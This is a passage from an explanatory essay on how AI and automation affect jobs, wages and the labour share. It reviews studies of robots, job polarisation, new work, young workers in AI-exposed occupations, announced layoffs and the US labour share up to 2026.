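To see how this fits with the regional results, imagine a town with two furniture makers, each with 100 employees. One buys robots, cuts its prices, wins orders from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 80. A study of firms would find that the adopter gained 10 jobs, or 30 relative to its rival, but a study of towns would find that this one lost 10. Acemoglu and Restrepo, with Claire Lelarge, found a similar pattern in French data in *Competing with Robots*. Firms that bought robots grew, but total employment in their industries fell. If the rival had been abroad, the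 town would have gained jobs, which may partly explain why such studies find better results for exporting countries.

A company's report that it hired more people after adopting AI is weak evidence that AI creates jobs overall. Regional studies are better evidence of AI's overall effect on jobs.

### The decline of middle-paid jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, covers automation in general, not only robots. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980. Groups that lost more tasks had much worse wage growth, and these task losses accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the wage structure. The estimate relies partly on falling labour shares as a sign of automation, so anything else that lowered those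 shares could inflate it. They checked for growing market power and weaker unions, and concluded that neither played a major role. They also calculated that automation had raised productivity only modestly, so much of it was probably so-so automation.

*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), by David Autor, another MIT economist, describes how computers affected different jobs. Computers follow explicit rules quickly and cheaply, so they took over much of the work in middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping, typing and operating machines. Doctors and managers had to use judgement, which nobody could write down as a program, and computers made them more productive by giving them better information. Computers could not clean hotel rooms either, but people who would once have found office or factory jobs now competed for cleaning and care work, and this held down its already low pay.

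Economists call the result job polarisation. In his 2015 essay *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor calculated that sales, office and production jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. He attributes the decline to globalisation as well as automation.

Automation can also raise pay in the occupations it affects. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson point out that a worker must be able to do every task that remains in a job. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, only people who can do the hard ones still qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. Computers automated much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but left accounting clerks with the problem-solving and inventory clerks with the counting and stacking.

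| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated how expert each task was by how rare and specialised its vocabulary is. They acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have fallen because each clerk could do more bookkeeping and companies didn't need any more of it. Part of the rise in pay may have come from the lowest-paid clerks leaving, which increases average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

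### New kinds of work

Reinstatement is harder to measure than displacement because nobody keeps a list of new tasks. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) instead used new entries in the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. When enough people give a title that fits no existing entry, the bureau adds it, as it did with "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and a title for wind turbine technicians in 2010. By their estimate, about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

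These percentages are approximate. The bureau does not count the people under each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers had new jobs. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 paper by the same economists, who this time used what people had written on their forms. They found 18 percent of workers in 2011 to 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The later starting date explains some of the difference from 60 percent, but the older method probably also overstates new work. When Autor and colleagues checked that method against individual records from 1940, the number of people in new jobs rose less than one for one with the share of new titles.

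The occupations in which new work appears have changed more clearly than the total amount of new work. From 1940 to 1980, new work arose in much the same occupations that people already had, including middle-paid factory and office work. Reinstatement continued after 1980, but new work shifted away from middle-paid jobs to the professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. For college-educated workers, new professional jobs fully made up for the decline in new middle-paid ones. For people who had not gone to college, most of the replacement came in health and personal services that paid less.

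To find out what creates new work, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers did, such as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, such as a 2014 solar power patent that they linked to electrical engineers. Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new titles and jobs, while automation patents reduced employment and produced no new titles. To check that the inventions caused these changes in employment, they traced the patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held. The damage from automation seems to have grown since 1980 without a matching rise in the benefits of augmentation, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude for them to be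 sure.

The people who get new jobs are often not the ones who lost old ones. According to the MIT Stone Center, new work goes disproportionately to people under 30 and to the highly educated, and least often to those aged 55 to 64. It pays more than comparable existing work, but the advantage shrinks as more people learn the skills. Wages can also recover too late to help the people who lost their jobs, as happened to weavers in the Industrial Revolution. Autor notes that working-class living standards in that period took five decades to start rising after productivity surged.

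Governments can influence where new work appears. In 1950, the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the American government had factories built during the Second World War than in similar counties. The effect was about twice as large in manufacturing.

### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

For most of the computer age, programmers could not automate a great deal of work because they needed explicit rules for it, and the people who did the work could not state them. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed, "We can know more than we can tell." A lawyer, for example, can write a persuasive argument without being able to list the rules for doing so. AI systems learn from examples instead, so they can pick up skills that nobody has written down. They can draft contracts, write software, and do clerical work that was too irregular for older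 programs, such as answering a customer's complaint.

Autor wrote in 2024 that AI, unlike earlier computers, could improvise but was unreliable with facts and numbers. The models of late 2026 are much more reliable with both, and they also calculate and follow formal rules well, so unreliability now protects fewer office tasks from automation.

The long record of new job titles is less reassuring than it seems. Since 1980, graduates have found new work mainly in the professions, and AI now affects many tasks in those jobs. New tasks help workers only as long as people do them better than machines, and an AI system that learns quickly from examples might take over a new task before many people have built careers on it. But much work still requires someone to be physically present, and customers may prefer to deal with a person even when a machine is capable. Neither of these does much to protect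 a claims processor who wants to keep working in an office.

### Cheaper expertise and the middle class

Expertise pays well when it is both necessary and scarce. Autor compares air traffic controllers, whose median pay was $132,250 in 2022, with crossing guards, who earned a median of $33,380. Both prevent collisions, but controllers need years of training that few people have.

Autor argues that AI could let more people do well-paid expert work. With good advice from a machine, someone with basic medical training might make decisions that now require a doctor, and similar changes could happen in law, software and teaching. The gains would go to people in the middle rather than to an elite, reversing the effect of computers. He presents this as something societies could achieve if they use AI well, and says it is not a forecast.

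Some early evidence supported his view. Brynjolfsson and Unger cite a study of 5,000 customer-service workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among the newest and least skilled. But higher productivity need not mean higher pay. If a novice with an assistant can do nearly as well as a veteran, the employer has less reason to pay for the veteran's experience.

When technology supplies expertise that workers once needed, it can open an occupation to more people and lower its pay. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of satellite navigation and taxi drivers. Knowing the streets used to set good drivers apart, but once a device could give directions, many more people could do the job and it paid less. The newcomers may have earned more than in their previous jobs, but the experienced drivers lost out.

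Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimated how AI might affect the whole American labour market. Their model includes both automation and "simplification", in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. They used a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect wages, and had language models rate what AI could do to each task. In their scenario of moderate progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. The 90–10 ratio, which divides the wage near the top by the wage near the bottom, falls by 24 percent, enough to take it from 5 to 3.8. Almost all of this fall comes from simplification.

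The forecast is less favorable for office workers, as administrative occupations such as financial clerk shrink a lot while construction and manufacturing become more important. Verbal skills lose the most value, and a law degree loses value while an engineering degree gains. The forecast is also sensitive to the cost of adopting AI, which low-skilled workers have been slower to take up. When Althoff and Reichardt include that cost, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. With average wages almost flat, lower inequality would mean that many people in the upper half earn less.

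Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a harsher result for workers whom AI can replace. In their model, AI does the same work as customer-service staff, legal clerks and routine programmers. If AI can do an hour of such work for $12, no employer will pay a person $15, so these people keep working but their wages fall with the price of AI, even while the economy grows. Pay grows faster than GDP for the engineers who build AI, and at the same rate as GDP for doctors, teachers and managers.

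Doctors and teachers do well in the model because Jackson and Kanik assume that AI cannot replace them. Yet Autor hopes AI will let more people do expert work, including theirs, and if he is right, their pay should lag behind. Jackson and Kanik also assume that workers produce AI without data centres or chips, so their model cannot show how much income would go to the owners of capital.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent paper by Autor, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, is more guarded than Autor's 2024 essay. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, including "expertise-leveling", and regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers, because it makes new human expertise valuable instead of making existing expertise cheap. An AI tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job could still be good for nurses and patients. But if the tool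 keeps improving until someone with a week's training can use it equally well, the nurse's pay will come under the same pressure as the doctor's.

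## What has happened to jobs since 2022

Forecasts of AI's effect on American jobs have been far more dramatic than the changes in employment figures so far. In May 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, though the forecast period runs until 2030.

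### The Senate count of 97 million jobs

Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million lost jobs comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labour and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database and asked GPT-4.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to rate whether AI or automated machines could do each task within ten years. The possible ratings were not at all, with a person involved, partly, or fully.

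The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, giving core tasks double weight, and converted the average into a percentage of jobs lost. The result was 64 percent for accountants, 47 percent for truck drivers and 89 percent for fast-food workers. The staff then multiplied each percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, for a total of 97 million jobs, or about three in five.

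The weak step is converting tasks to jobs. Suppose machines could do 64 percent of the work of 100 accountants. If firms find it worthwhile to hand over only half of that, the remaining work needs 68 people. If accounting then becomes cheaper and clients buy a quarter more of it, firms need 85. The same rating could therefore mean losing 15 jobs or 64, because GPT-4.1's rating could not account for what the machines would cost or how much more customers would buy. The count also leaves out new tasks, which in the task model can restore demand for workers.

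Sanders's staff anticipated the point about new work, arguing that a factory worker cannot retrain as a programmer if AI takes the programming job too. That could happen, but it is a prediction about how capable AI will become, and the task ratings are not evidence for it. The staff also wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", acknowledged ChatGPT's limitations, and called the result one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. According to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, Republicans replied that too much regulation could give China an advantage, which has no bearing on whether the count is right.

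The number is also a poor guide to middle-class work. Five of the six occupations with the largest predicted losses are fast-food workers, freight movers, shop assistants, shelf stockers and cashiers. Many of those losses would require cheap, capable robots, and better office software would not cause them.

Task ratings are still useful for ranking occupations by how much AI could affect them. Occupations near the top are called AI-exposed, whether or not AI has changed them yet. Economists can then compare how employment has changed in exposed occupations and in the others.

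### Total employment

If AI were eliminating 97 million jobs evenly over ten years, employers would be cutting about 800,000 a month, not counting any jobs they added. In November 2026 they cut a net 6,000, according to the Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026), but economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had reported a gain of 165,000 for October.

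Unemployment nevertheless fell from 4.1 to 4 percent, the lowest since January 2025. Some of the drop may be due to the 178,000 people who left the workforce, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But with many baby boomers retiring and fewer immigrants arriving, some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

Hotels, restaurants and bars lost the most jobs in November, more than 26,000. Transport and warehousing lost nearly 13,000 and government 12,000. None of these sectors is an obvious place for office AI to replace workers first, and the monthly figures change so much when revised that one month of losses is weak evidence for any conclusion.

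The total number of jobs can stay stable while workers shift from one kind of work to another, so the Budget Lab at Yale has tracked the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share in the occupations most at risk should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first results, which show a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tracking the mix would detect a large move out of office work, but it would miss a firm that stopped hiring 23-year-olds and kept more 45-year-olds in the same occupation.

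### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this kind of change in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. To avoid mistaking ADP's growth for hiring, they kept only firms that were in the data throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment by age. They published the first version in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

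They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

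Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell. The declines in employment were mostly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified from Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly worked alongside the AI. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed occupations as in others, so employers seem to have adjusted their hiring of young people more than their pay.

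The age pattern may exist because new graduates mostly offer textbook knowledge, which AI has also learned, while older colleagues have experience that nobody has written down. Occupations that rely on formal knowledge had slower growth in entry-level jobs, but that relationship is no longer statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

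### Why the gap is not a count of lost jobs

Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have become junior programmers become nurses instead. The exposed group now has 90 people and the other has 110. The exposed group is therefore 18 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other, although all 200 people still have jobs. The gap is this large because each person who switches both shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the group it is compared with.

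Something like this explains much of the real figure. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026 there were about 51 in the most exposed occupations and about 47 in the others, so the total had fallen by 2 percent, to 98. This age group still did worse than the older ones, which all grew, by as much as 11 percent for workers aged 35 to 40.

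Workers aged 22 to 25 also made up only about 7 percent of employment in the sample, so an 11 percent fall in their employment in exposed jobs comes to roughly half a percent of all employment. That is too small to show up in Yale's measure of the occupational mix, especially when older people in the same occupations are doing well, so the two studies do not really conflict.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out companies founded after January 2021, some of which may have hired the graduates that older firms did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed. In the survey, it fell only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

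The two sources disagree mostly on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. They nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The gap therefore looks real in the industries where most people would expect AI to matter, but 19 percent is not a reliable figure for the whole country.

### Interest rates, overhiring and other suspects

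The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and several other shocks hit employers around the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations by adding them as controls. The estimates below show how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, using firms that were in the ADP data from 2018.

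| Characteristics of the occupation held constant | Relative fall (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, among others, have pointed to interest rates as an explanation. Controlling for sensitivity to rates makes almost no difference, partly because the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office employers.

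Another possible cause is that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change in 2022 could have had a similar effect, because it stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. If these explained the gap, it should mostly disappear when the technology industry is excluded. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

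Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that it discourages firms from hiring beginners, who are hard to train remotely, and they find that accounting for it greatly weakens the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could but did not get that result, possibly because they used different data. They also found a gap in exposed jobs that people usually cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work does not easily explain that gap.

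Controlling for education weakens the AI explanation the most, cutting the estimate in half. With all three controls, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. Graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for degrees may remove part of AI's effect. A similar gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, so trouble among graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

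The timing gives some support to both sides. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on those in the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and then fell back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned them, by late 2022, to roughly their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, so a simple return to normal does not explain them. However, Morgan Frank and colleagues have found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be responsible for the entire decline.

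Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. AI probably explains part of the gap, and more of it in the past two years than before. They report that young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen most in the states that use AI most, which is consistent with this reading, although those states may differ in other ways.

### Evidence from Denmark

A more direct test is to ask which firms have adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

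They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Users earned more than non-users, but they already did so before chatbots existed. Of those who saved time, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks at work.

Early-career employment also fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and marketing. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. From October 2022 to December 2024, young workers' share of jobs dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms' adoption of AI could account for at most 0.14 points, or about a quarter of the decline.

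This is good evidence that adopting chatbots did not lead firms to cut young workers in those two years, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because comparing adopters with other firms misses any effect on both. A firm that doesn't use AI might still freeze graduate recruitment because its managers expect AI to do the work soon. It might also lose customers, and then staff, to a rival that uses AI, like the second furniture maker in the earlier example. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both problems but think the effects are small, because the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark remained stable at 20 percent.

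The Danish data also end in December 2024. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply their broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed American jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month. Other causes probably explain the earlier decline. The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because the Danish data stop at about the time an AI effect becomes visible in the United States. The models firms could buy by late 2026 were also far more capable than the chatbots in the Danish survey.

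### Unemployment among the young

Payroll records don't show what happens to people who fail to get a job. Kaymak (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. This matches the slowdown in hiring at ADP's clients, and it comes from a different kind of data.

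Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, expected any harm from AI to new graduates to be easiest to see in the summer of 2026. They found no jump in the graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two percentage points to the graduates' rate but did not change the result. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, which gives some support to Lambert and Schindler's argument.

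Their result suggests that most new graduates are finding some kind of work, and that claims of an unemployment crisis among them are premature. Jobs exposed to AI could still have been lost, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate would not show the loss.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its findings as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Insurance claims can show layoffs quickly, but they miss people who never got a first job, because those people usually aren't eligible.

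### Customer service

Customer service was one of the first jobs that companies tried to give to chatbots, and the Senate staff projected that 83 percent of American customer-service jobs would disappear within ten years. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data, the number of customer-service workers under 31 has fallen noticeably since ChatGPT's release, while the number of older ones has grown. Employment trends for stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, differ little by age.

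The pattern in customer service is a little surprising, because the job needs less experience than most office work and AI assistants helped the newest staff most in the study that Brynjolfsson and Unger cite. One explanation is that firms give the simple calls to machines and keep experienced people for the difficult ones.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to September 2025, employers attributed 17,375 layoffs to AI, according to a summary in AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. They attributed 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of government cuts.

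The number of layoffs that employers blamed on AI then rose quickly. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports about 50,000 in October 2025 alone, out of more than 150,000 announced layoffs. That would be almost three times the total for the previous nine months, so 50,000 is more likely the total for the year to date. If so, employers blamed AI for about 33,000 layoffs in October, still more than a fifth of the month's total.

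MIT FutureTech cautions that it is too early to know how much AI is to blame for layoffs, whatever companies say in public. By crediting AI, an executive can present a layoff as progress rather than as a result of weak sales or past overhiring. AI can also lead to layoffs without replacing any workers, if a company cuts staff to help pay for data centres.

The Senate staff list companies' statements about AI next to the number of people each has laid off, but the statements don't show that AI caused those layoffs. Amazon's chief executive said AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, while the 27,000 layoffs listed beside his statement go back to 2022. Microsoft said only that it is investing in AI. UPS was describing automation in general when it reported delivering the same volume with three million fewer hours of work. JPMorgan Chase forecast that its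 operations staff would shrink by about 10 percent over roughly five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. A bank can shrink its staff at that rate, about 2 percent a year, simply by not replacing everyone who leaves.

That is also why announced layoffs could understate AI's effect. If companies adjust mostly by hiring fewer people, as the payroll data suggest, they have no layoffs to announce. The Challenger figures can therefore overstate how many layoffs AI has caused and still undercount the jobs it has prevented.

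### Age, occupation and pay in the middle class

So far there is little evidence that AI has taken jobs from established middle-class workers. In the ADP sample, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent between late 2022 and June 2026. The number of older software developers and customer-service staff rose, while the number of their youngest colleagues fell. The critics have a better case about people trying to enter these occupations.

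Young people without degrees may have the most to lose. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extends to workers aged up to 30. Many of the exposed jobs are clerical, such as bookkeeping and filing, and have long given people without degrees a way into the middle class. The number of young home health aides has grown, but care work generally pays badly. A young person who moves from clerical work to care work still counts as employed, so total employment doesn't reflect that they may be much worse off.

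About 65 percent of women in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample work in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 50 percent of men. Since November 2022, employment in the most exposed group has fallen by 4.5 percent a year among women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5 percent a year among men the same age. Young women also did worse than young men in the least exposed jobs, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

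The evidence on pay is less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay for people of all ages who stayed with the same employer grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. But their data cover only base salaries, and many exposed professions receive a larger part of their pay in bonuses and shares. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records cover total earnings and show no effect up to the end of 2024.

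*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found much larger effects. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable change in employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The lowest-paid quarter did worst and top earners showed no significant effect, which would mean the losses fall more on the working class than on the middle class.

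Their figure for service workers, a decline of 24.3 percent, is large enough to be doubtful. Low-paid workers got unusually big raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and slower pay growth afterwards could partly be a return to normal. If AI had held down pay in exposed jobs by this much, some sign of it should also have appeared in the ADP records.

Average hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026, the smallest increase in almost six years and less than October's 3.3 percent inflation rate excluding food and energy. Krugman would expect weak pay growth alongside 4 percent unemployment if data centres were drawing capital away from other employers, but the war, tariffs or other factors could also explain it. Because pay growth has slowed across every kind of work, comparing occupations exposed to AI with the rest cannot show whether AI contributed.

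## How income could move from wages to capital

A slowdown in pay across every kind of work should show up in the labour share. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall of 11 points is approximate, because the figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 publication and may have been revised since.

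Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts the labor share in the third quarter 1.6 percent below its level a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point. A broader measure also fell. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income that quarter. Gross domestic income is the total that people, companies and governments earn from production, about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is about $330 billion. The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income.

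### When the share fell

Most of the decline in workers' share of national income happened before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share since 1947. It peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So at least seven of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000 were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT.

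The broader measure also began falling before AI was a likely cause. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) gives 53.0 percent for 2021, 51.7 for 2022, 51.5 for 2023, 51.4 for 2024 and 50.9 for 2025. The largest fall in those years came in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November. AI is a more plausible cause of the further 1.3-point drop between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, because by then companies were spending far more on AI and using it more.

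But prices explain much of what happened in 2026. The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of an hour's output, so it changes by roughly

growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in output prices.

In the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent, productivity at 1.4 percent and the prices of what businesses produce at 7.0 percent. The labour share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 5.7 percent, or 1.4 percent in the quarter, from 53.7 percent to 52.9 percent (revised a month later to 52.8). If prices had risen at an annual rate of 2 percent, the share would have been about 53.6 percent. Productivity grew more slowly that quarter than its long-run average of 2.1 percent, although GDN Online attributed the record low in the labour share to a productivity boom. Pay often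 takes longer to adjust than prices, so some of the fall may reverse.

The August figures implied that the labour share had fallen by a little over 3 percent in the year to the second quarter, but the November update revised the fall to 1.8 percent.

### What counts as labour income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labor share by dividing workers' compensation by the value of output in the nonfarm business sector, which covers about 76 percent of the economy. The sector excludes government, nonprofit institutions, farms and owner-occupied homes. Compensation includes benefits and employers' payroll taxes as well as wages.

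Self-employed people's income is hard to divide between labour and capital, because nobody records how much of it is pay for work and how much is a return on what they own. The bureau assumes that an hour of their work is worth the same as an average employee's hour, and it leaves anything they earn above that out of the labour share. Suppose a self-employed architect works 2,000 hours and earns $150,000, while the average employee costs $50 an hour. The bureau counts $100,000 as labour income and the other $50,000 as non-labour income, even if all she owns is a laptop. DiSalvo and York estimate in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income* that this method treated less than a fifth of self-employment income as a return on capital in 1990 and treats about half that way today. Some of the measured decline in the labour share since 1990 therefore comes from the method.

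DiSalvo and York work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes. Their larger complaint is that readers who are told labour gets about half of gross income tend to assume that the owners of capital get the other half. DiSalvo and York break down income for the second quarter of 2026 to show where it went.

| Part of gross domestic income | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
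| Wages, salaries and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Income of proprietors and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Depreciation only replaces buildings and machines that have worn out, and tariffs go to the government. Excluding depreciation and taxes, employees receive 68.3 percent of what is left, capital 22.6 percent and proprietors 9.1 percent. Employees received about 69 percent in the late 1940s and about 75 percent in the 1970s. DiSalvo and York conclude that the labour share rose and then fell back to where it started, and that it is within its historical range.

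DiSalvo and York are right that capital does not take half of income, but their claim that labour's share has only returned to its late-1940s level is less convincing. Proprietors, many of them farmers, received another 18 percent of net income in the late 1940s, and DiSalvo and York think that most proprietors' income is pay for work. If all of it is counted as pay, labour's share was about 87 percent in the late 1940s, about 85 percent in the 1970s and 77 percent in 2026. Capital's share rose from about 13 percent to 22.6 percent over the whole period, and more than half of that rise has come since 2000. The increase since 2000 is 5.6 percentage points, or about $1.3 trillion a year out of $23.7 trillion in net income. The largest jump was in 2020 and 2021, before the release of the AI tools that critics worry about.

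Depreciation matters in the AI boom because chips lose their value quickly. Goldman puts AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion. If two-thirds of that buys hardware that lasts five years, and investment continues at the same rate, about $400 billion of hardware would wear out annually after five years. Customers would have to pay enough to replace it, and those payments would lower the gross labour share by around 0.6 points without making anyone richer. Future record lows in the gross share will therefore need more careful reading than past ones.

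Long (2026) makes a different objection in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, which is that profits are not the same as money paid to shareholders. From early 2015 to early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68 percent and after-tax profits rose 113 percent, but dividends and interest together rose only 52 percent, while the profits that companies kept rose 168 percent.

This is a weak defence, because retained profits still belong to the shareholders, who can sell their shares for more if the company invests the money well. Hyperscalers paid for most of the early data-centre boom out of retained profits, so excluding these from capital's gains would exclude the money that critics of AI spending are talking about. Long's stronger point is that rental income, much of it the estimated value to homeowners of living in their own homes, rose 92 percent. That is a gain for capital,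 but many middle-class families share in it.

### Older causes of the decline

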